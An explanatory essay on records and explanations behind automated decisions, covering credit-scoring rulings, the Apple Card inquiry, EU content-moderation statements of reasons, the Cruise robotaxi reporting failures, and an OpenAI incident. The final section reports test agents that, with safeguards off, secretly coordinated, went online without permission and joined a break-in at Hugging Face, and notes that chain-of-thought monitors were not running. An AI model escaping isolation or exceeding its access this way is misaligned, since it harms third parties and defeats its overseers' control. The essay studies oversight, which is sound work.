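Austria's supreme administrative court has since limited who can use the right (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. Two years later he asked the credit agency for information, and the lower court held that the agency owed him an explanation. It found that the retailer could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments, and it considered that possibility enough. The agency objected that it should not have to explain just because it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

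On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling. It held, as it had in December 2025, that Article 15(1)(h) applies only when an automated decision has actually been made and significantly affects the person. The lower court had not established whether the retailer had refused the man anything.

This is a fair reading of the article, which concerns decisions that were actually made. But it partly reopens the gap that the SCHUFA judgment was meant to close. The agency's records show that the retailer looked up a score, but only the retailer's records could show what it did next, and those were seven years old by then, if it had kept them. A person's right to an explanation from one company may therefore depend on a record that another company has deleted. The energy customer had his two emails as evidence, but someone who was never shown the option to pay by invoice would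 have no evidence.

The law may change again, because the Court of Justice has received another request to rule on automated credit checks under Article 22 (Kellner and Legath, 2025, *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*).

### The Apple Card inquiry

An earlier American case shows what a regulator can find out when one company holds most of the records. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service, although the card was advertised as created by Apple, "not a bank".

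That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference or the algorithm behind it. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Within days the bank looked at both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

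The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department read several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met their representatives, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. It also obtained the bank's lending data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

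The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means deliberately judging people by their sex or another prohibited characteristic. *Disparate impact* means applying a rule that looks neutral but leads to unequal outcomes. The department found no policy of giving women lower limits. It also compared applicants using regression, a statistical method that holds other factors constant, and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It concluded that there was no evidence of either kind of unlawful discrimination.

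When the department asked about each person who had complained to it, the bank could also give the reasons for its decision, such as the person's credit score, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other a single card. The bank was able to retrieve the reasons behind the results of an algorithm the entrepreneur had called a "black box", but it hadn't given them to the staff who answered the phone.

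The department criticised the bank for this lack of transparency and for its customer service. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal against their credit limit, a rule the bank dropped once the complaints became public. The department thought the bank had hurried to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for customers surprised by their terms. American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for the amount or terms they granted, so a woman with a very low limit was not entitled to an explanation.

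The companies later published an account of the data that the bank used. In June 2020 they also started a programme that gave some rejected applicants steps to follow to qualify, such as reducing their debts. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them for a card. These steps resemble Petra's two changes, but they are advice about the future and do not necessarily tell people which entry in their file counted against them. That can matter because the entry may be wrong. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission report, which the department cited, found errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing in 5% of consumers' credit reports.

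The department published no coefficients or margins of error from its regression, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust. Because the regression compared men and women with equivalent credit histories, it also cannot show whether women have had the same chance as men to build those histories. The department warned that income, assets and credit history reflect past discrimination, and that a lender can obey the law while its scores perpetuate the effects of that discrimination.

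## Content moderation in the EU: standard reasons produced from internal records on a very large scale

CK had to ask for an explanation of her credit profile and then spend years in court over it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, people should get an explanation without asking when an online service restricts what they posted. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to send "a clear and specific statement of reasons", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. They must do this when they remove, hide or demote a post, stop payments or suspend an account because they consider the content illegal or against their own terms.

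Article 24(5) requires online platforms, the hosting services that also make the material public, to send every statement of reasons to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anybody can search. Platforms must remove personal data first. The largest platforms began filing in 2023, and according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, all others except micro and small firms had to file from 17 February 2024.

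### From a rule to a statement

Suppose Helena runs a small museum's page and posts a photo of an antisemitic poster from 1941, with a caption explaining who printed it and why. The platform's policy staff, the designers here, have written a rule against hateful images, with an exception for education. Its developers have trained a classifier to find hateful images. The classifier gives the photo a score of 0.94, high enough to send it to a moderator at a contractor. The moderator is the user of the AI system, and Helena is the affected person. The moderator's screen shows the photo without the caption, and she confirms the removal after seven seconds. Software then picks the standard paragraph for that rule and sends it to Helena.

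Helena reads that her photo broke the rules on hateful conduct. The paragraph she received doesn't mention the exception, or that nobody read her caption. The policy team knows why the exception exists, the developers know that the classifier ignores captions, and the contractor knows what was on the moderator's screen. The statement sent to Helena contains little more than the result of the last step.

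The European Commission's *API and Schema* page lists the fields of a statement. It doesn't prescribe where a platform should get the information, but in Helena's case the sources might be these.

| Field | Compulsory? | Internal record that could fill it | Helena's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction and starting date | Yes | Enforcement log | Photo removed on 3 June |
| Facts and circumstances relied on | Yes | Moderator's notes, or a template | "We reviewed your content" |
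| Ground: illegal, or against the terms | Yes | Rule the moderator selected | Against the terms |
| Which term, and why the content breaks it | Yes, for this ground | Policy document, or a template | "Hateful conduct" and a standard sentence |
| Category from the Commission's list | Yes | Staff's table matching the platform's rules to the list | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Further categories and keywords | No | The same table | Blank |
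| Type of content and date of posting | Yes | Upload record | Image, 2 June |
| Countries where the restriction applies | Yes | Enforcement settings | Whole EU |
| What prompted the decision | Yes | Queue of complaints, or classifier log | Platform's own initiative |
| Whether software detected the content | Yes | Classifier log | Yes |
| Whether software made the decision | Yes | Moderation log | Partly |
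| Platform's reference number | Yes | Case file | A string of letters and digits |

The missing caption could appear only in the free text. There is no field for the classifier's version or score, for the contractor, or for what the moderator saw. The label "partly" automated would be equally accurate if she had studied the whole post for an hour.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database also leaves out the post and the information on how to challenge the decision, which matters only to the person concerned. A researcher can therefore read that a platform removed an image as hateful, but cannot see the image to judge whether it was. Researchers can apply for more data under another article of the DSA, but this route has not been reliable so far.

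### 21 million statements a day

In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

That percentage is of little use for understanding posts like Helena's, because statements from a few shopping services dominate the total. Kieran Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a website that breaks the figures down by platform, shows that Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month about products it has delisted. Platforms also choose the label themselves, and some make odd choices.

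### What the statements explain

In November 2026, Brandes tested the database against his ten questions for a decision record, the ones Ms Carr might have answered about Daniel's housing benefit. He began with the schema, the list of fields, to see how much a platform could explain if it filled in every field.

The fields allow a full answer to four of the questions: what material the decision rested on, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. This counts the platform's name as a full answer to "who". The fields allow a partial answer to two more, what somebody asserted about the content and what the decision does not establish. There is no field for why the matter was open to doubt, what must stay true for the restriction to hold, whether somebody could repeat the decision, or where to challenge it. The last gap is less serious than it looks, because Article 17 requires platforms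 to include this information in the statement they send to the person.

He then read real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. He put the 396 platforms in the database's list into random order and took one statement from each until he had 25. The free text in only two of them addressed any of the four questions that have no field. One described somebody as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least indicates doubt. The other told a host that updating some registration details would allow short-term stays again.

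The free text was no more informative about why the content fell under the rule, although this question has a field. Platforms must explain this, and Brandes had expected most of them to do so, but 18 of the 25 statements gave no reason in any free text. Of these, 15 repeated the ground or category, described the procedure, or named no rule. The other three named a more specific rule but did not identify what in the item had broken it. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts.

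In one of the better statements, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use. It named both permissions, so a developer reading the statement would know what to fix.

A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked its grades, but no second person graded them independently. The result also depends on what counts as a reason. Under a stricter definition that accepts only a fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 statements gave no reason. Brandes took one statement per platform, so a small national marketplace counts for as much as Google Shopping. A sample of 25 statements also cannot support an estimate for 3.8 billion. He read only the public copies, and the messages people received may have contained more.

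Still, the finding fits earlier research. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites studies in which the free text was often formulaic, platforms rarely used the optional fields, and nearly half of the platforms examined gave nothing meaningful beyond the compulsory category. It also cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law.

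Ranucci and colleagues suspect that the form encourages vague answers. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its keywords include nudity, age restrictions and goods the platform does not permit, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either category and has no guidance on which to prefer. The Commission probably made this worse in July 2025, when it dropped the separate category for pornography.

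Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort 447 policy documents from 31 large services into the Commission's categories. The catch-all category received 21.4% of the labels and was the only one that appeared on every service. But a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels in a test sample, so the overlap in the published list is the stronger evidence. They recommend more compulsory fields and separate lists for different kinds of service, since a marketplace and an encyclopedia currently have to use the same one.

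### Two counts of the same decisions

The largest platforms also have to publish regular reports on their moderation. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), these reports cover topics including the error rates of automated systems and the qualifications and languages of moderators. Since July 2025 the platforms have had to use a common template, so the reports can be compared with the database.

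*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with their first reports on the new template. The table shows, in millions, how often each platform restricted something under its own terms and on its own initiative. The two columns should roughly agree.

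| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Different labels explain some of the differences. Snapchat, for example, filed 1.76 million statements about notices of illegal content, but its report contains only 2,961 such actions. Labels can't explain everything, because Snapchat seems to have filed only about 2.4 million statements of all kinds, while it reported nearly 20 million actions on its own initiative. Some of the missing statements may not have been required, since the DSA exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. An outsider cannot tell how much of the gap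 this exemption explains.

The labels for automation are no more reliable. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no statement as fully automated. Some platforms also filed statements late, with a median delay after the decision of 31 days at X and 18 days at TikTok, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day.

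An overseer with two accounts of the same conduct can notice when they conflict, but needs the platform's internal logs to find out which is right. Neither the public nor most researchers can see those logs. Until someone with access checks them, the 43% in the database is best read as the share of decisions that platforms labelled fully automated.

### What happens when somebody appeals

Helena can complain to the platform. Under Article 21 of the DSA, she can also go to a certified independent dispute settlement body, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube and lets people submit disputes for free. Its staff ask the platform for the post and check whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own rules. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the result.

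For this kind of review, the post itself matters more than the statement of reasons. If the Centre's staff received Helena's photo with its caption, they could see for themselves that the exception for education applied. Similarly, a Czech photographer went to the Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed a nude portrait. The nipples were blurred, as Facebook's rules require. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Facebook restored the photo in March 2026.

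Staff at Appeals Centre Europe often never see the disputed content. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes how it started to issue "default decisions" in favour of the person who complained when a platform did not supply the content. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the Centre made more than 1,500 decisions. RTÉ reported that the Centre found against the platforms in over three-quarters of them and that about two-thirds of those findings were defaults, which makes defaults roughly half of all its decisions.

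The share has since grown. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, which overlaps with the earlier period. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and made 10,285 decisions:

- In 1,714 cases (17%), staff saw the content and disagreed with the platform.
- In 1,193 cases (12%), they saw the content and agreed with the platform.
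- In 7,378 cases (72%), the platform did not supply the content and the Centre decided by default.

People who complained therefore won 88% of the time, but most of these wins were default decisions, which establish only that the platform did not send the content. They give the person no explanation and identify no mistake for the platform to correct.

Suspended accounts are the main problem. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but by the end of March 2026 it had been able to review the content in fewer than 150. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some replied that they could not find it, and others sent something of little use, such as the person's profile text. If a platform really cannot find the post that led it to close an account, its own staff cannot review the decision properly either. If it can find the post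 but won't send it, the platform has the record it needs and is withholding it. Neither the Centre nor the person who lost the account can tell which is the case.

Platforms may have legitimate reasons to withhold content. YouTube supplied no content in the first period, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. A YouTube spokesperson quoted by Black Belt News Network replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing people's data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

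Where the Centre's staff did see the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so this rate does not apply to content moderation as a whole. Facebook reported that 96% of what its automated systems flagged broke the rules, while the Centre disagreed with 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Both figures could be right. If software removed 100 million posts and 4% of the removals were mistakes, users would have good reason to dispute four million of them.

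The Centre disagreed with platforms most often, in 63% of the cases it reviewed, when they had left up a reported post. Many of these cases came from civil society groups, so they are not typical either. People who report a post have a weaker right to an explanation than people who wrote one. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, points out that a platform must tell them its decision but does not have to explain why a reported advertisement stays up. Decisions to leave content up do not appear in the Transparency Database, which contains only restrictions.

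Platforms don't consistently report back to the Centre, so nobody knows how often they follow its decisions. The Centre had made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### Should the reasons be standard?

A platform can defend standard wording on grounds of volume. Spending one minute writing each of the 21 million daily statements would take about 44,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Standard text also reaches people immediately and needs legal review and translation only once. The DSA leaves room for it by requiring reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci and colleagues note that no benchmark defines how precise that is.

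A platform also has to consider people who want to evade its rules. A scammer who learns which word triggered the filter will change the word. Petra's letter about her phone contract would reveal only a little of a long scoring formula, but a scammer with 1,000 accounts can learn more by collecting a letter for each one. The exemption for spam deals with part of this problem, but it doesn't cover people who post one carefully worded threat at a time.

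Critics reply that people cannot contest a reason they were never given. Ranucci and colleagues describe the prevailing view among researchers as "formal compliance without substantive insight". On that view, platforms fill in the form, but neither the person concerned nor the public learns much from it.

The critics have the better of this argument for most decisions. The arithmetic shows that people cannot write 21 million statements by hand, but software can insert a specific fact into a standard sentence. Helena could have received this:

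> We removed your photo because it shows an image that our rules on hateful conduct prohibit. We allow such images in posts that explain their history. Our moderator saw your photo but not your caption. If the caption explains the image, you can appeal and a moderator will read the caption.

Only the third sentence depends on her case, and a platform that logs what its moderators see could add it automatically. Including that sentence wouldn't help anyone evade the filter. The method works less well when a classifier acts alone, because a score of 0.94 comes without a reason. The platform would then have to rely on a model explanation, which may be wrong. A platform may also prefer the vaguer message, because telling people that nobody read their captions would bring in more appeals, which it would have to pay moderators to read.

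## The Cruise robotaxi collision of October 2023: full internal records and an incomplete account to regulators

Appeals Centre Europe often cannot review a decision because the platform does not send it the post. Cruise, by contrast, a San Francisco robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), had a video of its car dragging a woman along the street and tried to show it to officials the next day. But its staff did not bring up the dragging themselves, and its three regulators finished their first conversations with the company without knowing about it.

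Cruise designed, built and ran its cars, so it held nearly all the records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was its federal regulator. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated paid rides.

After the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the collision. Cruise filed both reports with the CPUC on 25 January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

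### What the car did

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at about 19 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

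Exponent traced this second movement through five steps:

1. The car had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Then the tracking became intermittent. Just before the Cruise car reached her, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
2. The car detected a collision. To locate it, the software used the latest tracking data, which put her beside the car, and so it classified a frontal collision as a side collision.
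3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the design prescribed a milder response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the location, and the car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph.
5. The left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

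The car therefore stopped because of a wheel reading, without having detected that it was dragging a person. After a collision, the software responds to anything that isn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out a failure to recognise her as a pedestrian as the reason the car drove on.

Investigators could not have explained the car's second movement from the logs alone. The logs showed the car pulling over, as its designers intended after some collisions. To see the mistake, investigators also needed the design documents, which set out different responses to frontal and side collisions. Exponent's engineers studied both, went through the recorded data frame by frame, inspected the car and questioned Cruise's engineers. They also compared the car with a human driver and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would have noticed the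 impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise may not have needed outsiders to find the fault, since its engineers had already done their own analysis. But after October, regulators had little reason to trust Cruise's own findings. Exponent's independence was limited because it relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Cruise also redacted much of the technical analysis in the public copy.

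When Cruise published the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent had written more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable". To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before. Braking between those two times might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

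### How soon Cruise's staff knew

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, so executives spent much of the night working out how to correct them. Meanwhile, evidence that the Cruise car had moved a second time was accumulating elsewhere in the company.

| Evidence | When it existed | When it reached the staff handling the crisis |
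|---|---|---|
| What remote operators in Arizona saw | At the time of the collision | 10 to 12 October, when a colleague interviewed them |
| Data on the car's movement, sent to the remote centre | Within seconds | 3.45 a.m. on 3 October |
| A contractor's photos of the scene | That night; in the incident database by 2.23 a.m. | Unknown |
| The full 45-second video from nine cameras | 2.14 a.m. | 6.28 a.m. |

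According to the colleague's notes, one operator could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of the two operators, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. The contractor had found blood two or three car lengths behind the car. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5.11 a.m. on, but its records do not show who looked at the contractor's photos. Staff did not notice the full video for four hours because Cruise's system notified them only after processing all the car's data.

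At 3.45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the movement data that the car had probably driven on with the woman underneath, and told 77 colleagues in a chat channel. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6.45 a.m. Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed any officials.

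Cruise's chief legal officer told Quinn Emanuel that he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Two of the four employees who met the city's transport, police and fire officials that afternoon had never seen the full video.

### What each authority saw and heard

Cruise's usual practice was to play a video and wait for questions. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself".

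| Authority | What Cruise showed on 3 October | What its staff said that day about the dragging | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office | Full video, over a poor connection | Nothing | The office asked for nothing more |
| NHTSA | Part of the full video; the connection kept failing | Nothing | Full video the same afternoon; written descriptions on 2 November (recall report) and 3 November (30-day report) |
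| DMV | Disputed; probably the full video, over a poor connection | Nothing explicit | Full video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, perhaps six times | Confirmed it when officials asked | |
| CPUC | Nothing | Nothing | Full video and an incomplete written account on 19 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes, and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. The regulators didn't ask because they didn't see the movement in the video, which kept freezing or going blank. The engineer playing the video paused it just after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it.

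During the discussion, someone said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Accounts differ on whether the engineer or a regulator said it first. The engineer was probably talking about the rescue, but weeks later his colleagues worried that the regulators had taken him to mean the car never moved. As the meeting ended, the regulators thanked Cruise and called the video "worth 1000 words".

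The California DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security analysts examined the engineer's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but they could not establish which video he had played or how much of it.

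Two employees recalled that the engineer had told the DMV that the car went to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe, controlled stop. Nobody could have inferred from it that a woman was under the car. Cruise used the same term in its written answer to the CPUC on 19 October, which described the pullover but not the dragging. Cruise and the CPUC also disagree about whether the company offered on 3 October to show the video. Cruise's employee said he had offered, and some internal messages from later that month support him, but the CPUC's analyst said in a sworn declaration that the employee had not.

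In the afternoon meeting with city officials, by contrast, the video played without interruption, and a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. A Cruise employee seeing the video for the first time thought, "what the hell, why is the car moving again". Viewers could therefore notice the dragging if they could watch the video properly, replay it and ask questions. But the video had no sound, and only one of its nine panels showed the dragging. Some employees recalled that DMV officials looked away in shock at the woman's injuries. No video could have shown regulators that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision.

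Cruise also kept the dragging from the press. Its communications team drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, before anyone on the team knew the car had moved again. Staff kept giving the statement to reporters well into the afternoon of 3 October, though senior members of the team knew by then that it was false. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician told its reporter about it.

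### The reports to NHTSA

Since 2021, a standing general order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. In 2023 Cruise had to report within a day and send updates after 10 and 30 days. Each report had to include a written description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal drafted the one-day report, which left out the car's second movement, when it dragged the pedestrian. He said he did not know about it. Company rules required approval from the deputy general counsel, who had called the movement the biggest issue that morning. A second lawyer, who had noticed that the NHTSA video cut out before the car moved again, suggested changes. One revision replaced "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car with "deflecting" her. Nobody discussed adding the dragging, and Cruise filed the report at 2.37 p.m.

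For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, particularly news of the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no". The colleague meant only that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took him to mean that there were no updates of any kind. The paralegal then checked the incident database, found no updates and told NHTSA that there were none. A lawyer would have reviewed the report only if the paralegal had decided that something had changed.

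Some employees argued that the order covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected this argument because the order explicitly covers post-crash details. Of the three reports, only the 30-day one described the second movement, and Cruise added that description after pressure from GM.

### Bad judgement or concealment?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Nobody took charge of disclosure. Each team prepared separately, and only the engineer with the video attended all four meetings. Nobody brought the teams together afterwards, so nobody noticed that only one group of officials had discussed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel recommended a small team responsible for dealing with regulators, which resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers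 in advance.

The blogger Luu, who published condensed notes on the report, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. That may be true, but Cruise was running cars on public roads, where the industry's usual openness may not be enough.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to mislead the regulators. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 p.m. on 3 October and showed it to city officials two hours later. Hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense if Cruise was showing it to other agencies that might pass it on. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA.

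However, two interviewees said that an employee who attended the DMV meeting had seemed relieved afterwards that the officials hadn't noticed the dragging. As Quinn Emanuel pointed out, this relief does not prove that anyone had planned to hide the dragging. But it does mean that somebody knew the DMV had missed an important fact and did not correct it. Senior leaders also discussed whether to correct Cruise's public statement to the press and chose not to.

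Cruise later admitted more than Quinn Emanuel had found. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, November 2024) announced a criminal charge against the company for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay $500,000. The deferred prosecution agreement runs for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Prosecutors normally drop the charge under such an agreement if the company keeps to the terms.

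The admission concerns a written record, whereas Quinn Emanuel's evidence of good faith comes mostly from the video. For the written record, the admission should count for more than the findings of lawyers Cruise and GM had hired. It is still odd that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the one-day report. The admission was also part of a negotiated settlement, so no trial tested anyone's intent. Bad judgement remains a plausible explanation for Cruise's conduct in the meetings.

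### Consequences

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gave both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation as grounds for suspending Cruise's permits. The suspension began on 24 October 2023 and covered driverless testing and the commercial service, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Other consequences followed:

- Cruise stopped driverless operations in all its markets and recalled 950 cars to install software that would have kept the car still after this collision.
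- Eleven employees with a direct or indirect part in the briefings left. In December 2023 Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.
- The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. Cruise offered $75,000, while an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. The Products Liability Law Reporter adds that Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter for two years, or three if NHTSA chose to extend the order.
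- In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Would the reporting rules now require the missing facts?

The rules required the post-crash details in 2023. NHTSA said when it announced the settlement that two of Cruise's reports had failed to disclose them. The settlement agreement, which NHTSA published, also indicates how much detail the agency expects. Cruise had to review its earlier reports, and it amended four of them to add necessary details about "the role or performance" of the automated driving system. On that reading, a company should report both that its car dragged somebody and that the car tried to pull over. It could not report a cause that its engineers had not yet found, such as the error in the map.

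State rules were weaker. California's crash report form had space for a narrative, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit. The car in this collision had a deployment permit, so Cruise sent the DMV only an insurance form.

In 2025, NHTSA amended its standing order to give companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. A company in Cruise's position still has to report the dragging as long as the order requires post-crash details. The longer deadline gives its lawyers more time to learn what its engineers know, but Cruise's engineers had presented their analysis to senior leaders two hours before the company filed its one-day report. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 7 October, the day after *Forbes* reported the dragging. Three days after that, Cruise told NHTSA that it had no updates.

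## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: outside investigators working from a laboratory's own records

After AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read its internal records, question its staff and ask for more data. The researchers took no fee, unlike the law firm Cruise paid to find out what Cruise staff had told regulators. But OpenAI decided which dates the researchers could investigate, and it could remove anything confidential from their report.

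OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents, with some safeguards switched off, and meant each agent to work alone and without free access to the internet. But the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and hundreds of them, without being told to, joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the designer, developer, deployer and user of the agents, and it also employed the first people who could have noticed a problem.

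### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the sequence of events below comes from these two documents.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
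| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline and replaced it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had found intruders in its systems | Locked them out |
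| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that the intruders were AI agents, but not whose | Told the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI had heard about the Hugging Face break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

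The staff who responded on 27 June had already identified the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response were still not aware of the message board or its significance eight days later. Employees at Cruise had also known the important fact before it reached the people who most needed it.

The July responders repaired the server, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. But they seem to have treated the problem as an ordinary security breach, where the job is to find out how the intruder got in and close the gap. Somebody who studied the models might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were helping each other, and whether they would do it again on a new server. The agents were helping each other again within a day of the restart. OpenAI now accepts that behaviour of this kind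 does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

The agents had also been leaving a written record of their intentions. A model of this kind works through a problem in text, known as its *chain of thought*, before it acts. OpenAI had software that monitored this text for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

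OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how well its staff did. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary, published on the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. OpenAI concedes more in the summary, because "should" implies that somebody made a mistake.

### What each company's logs could show

When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to read the log, put the events in order, list the credentials that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days.

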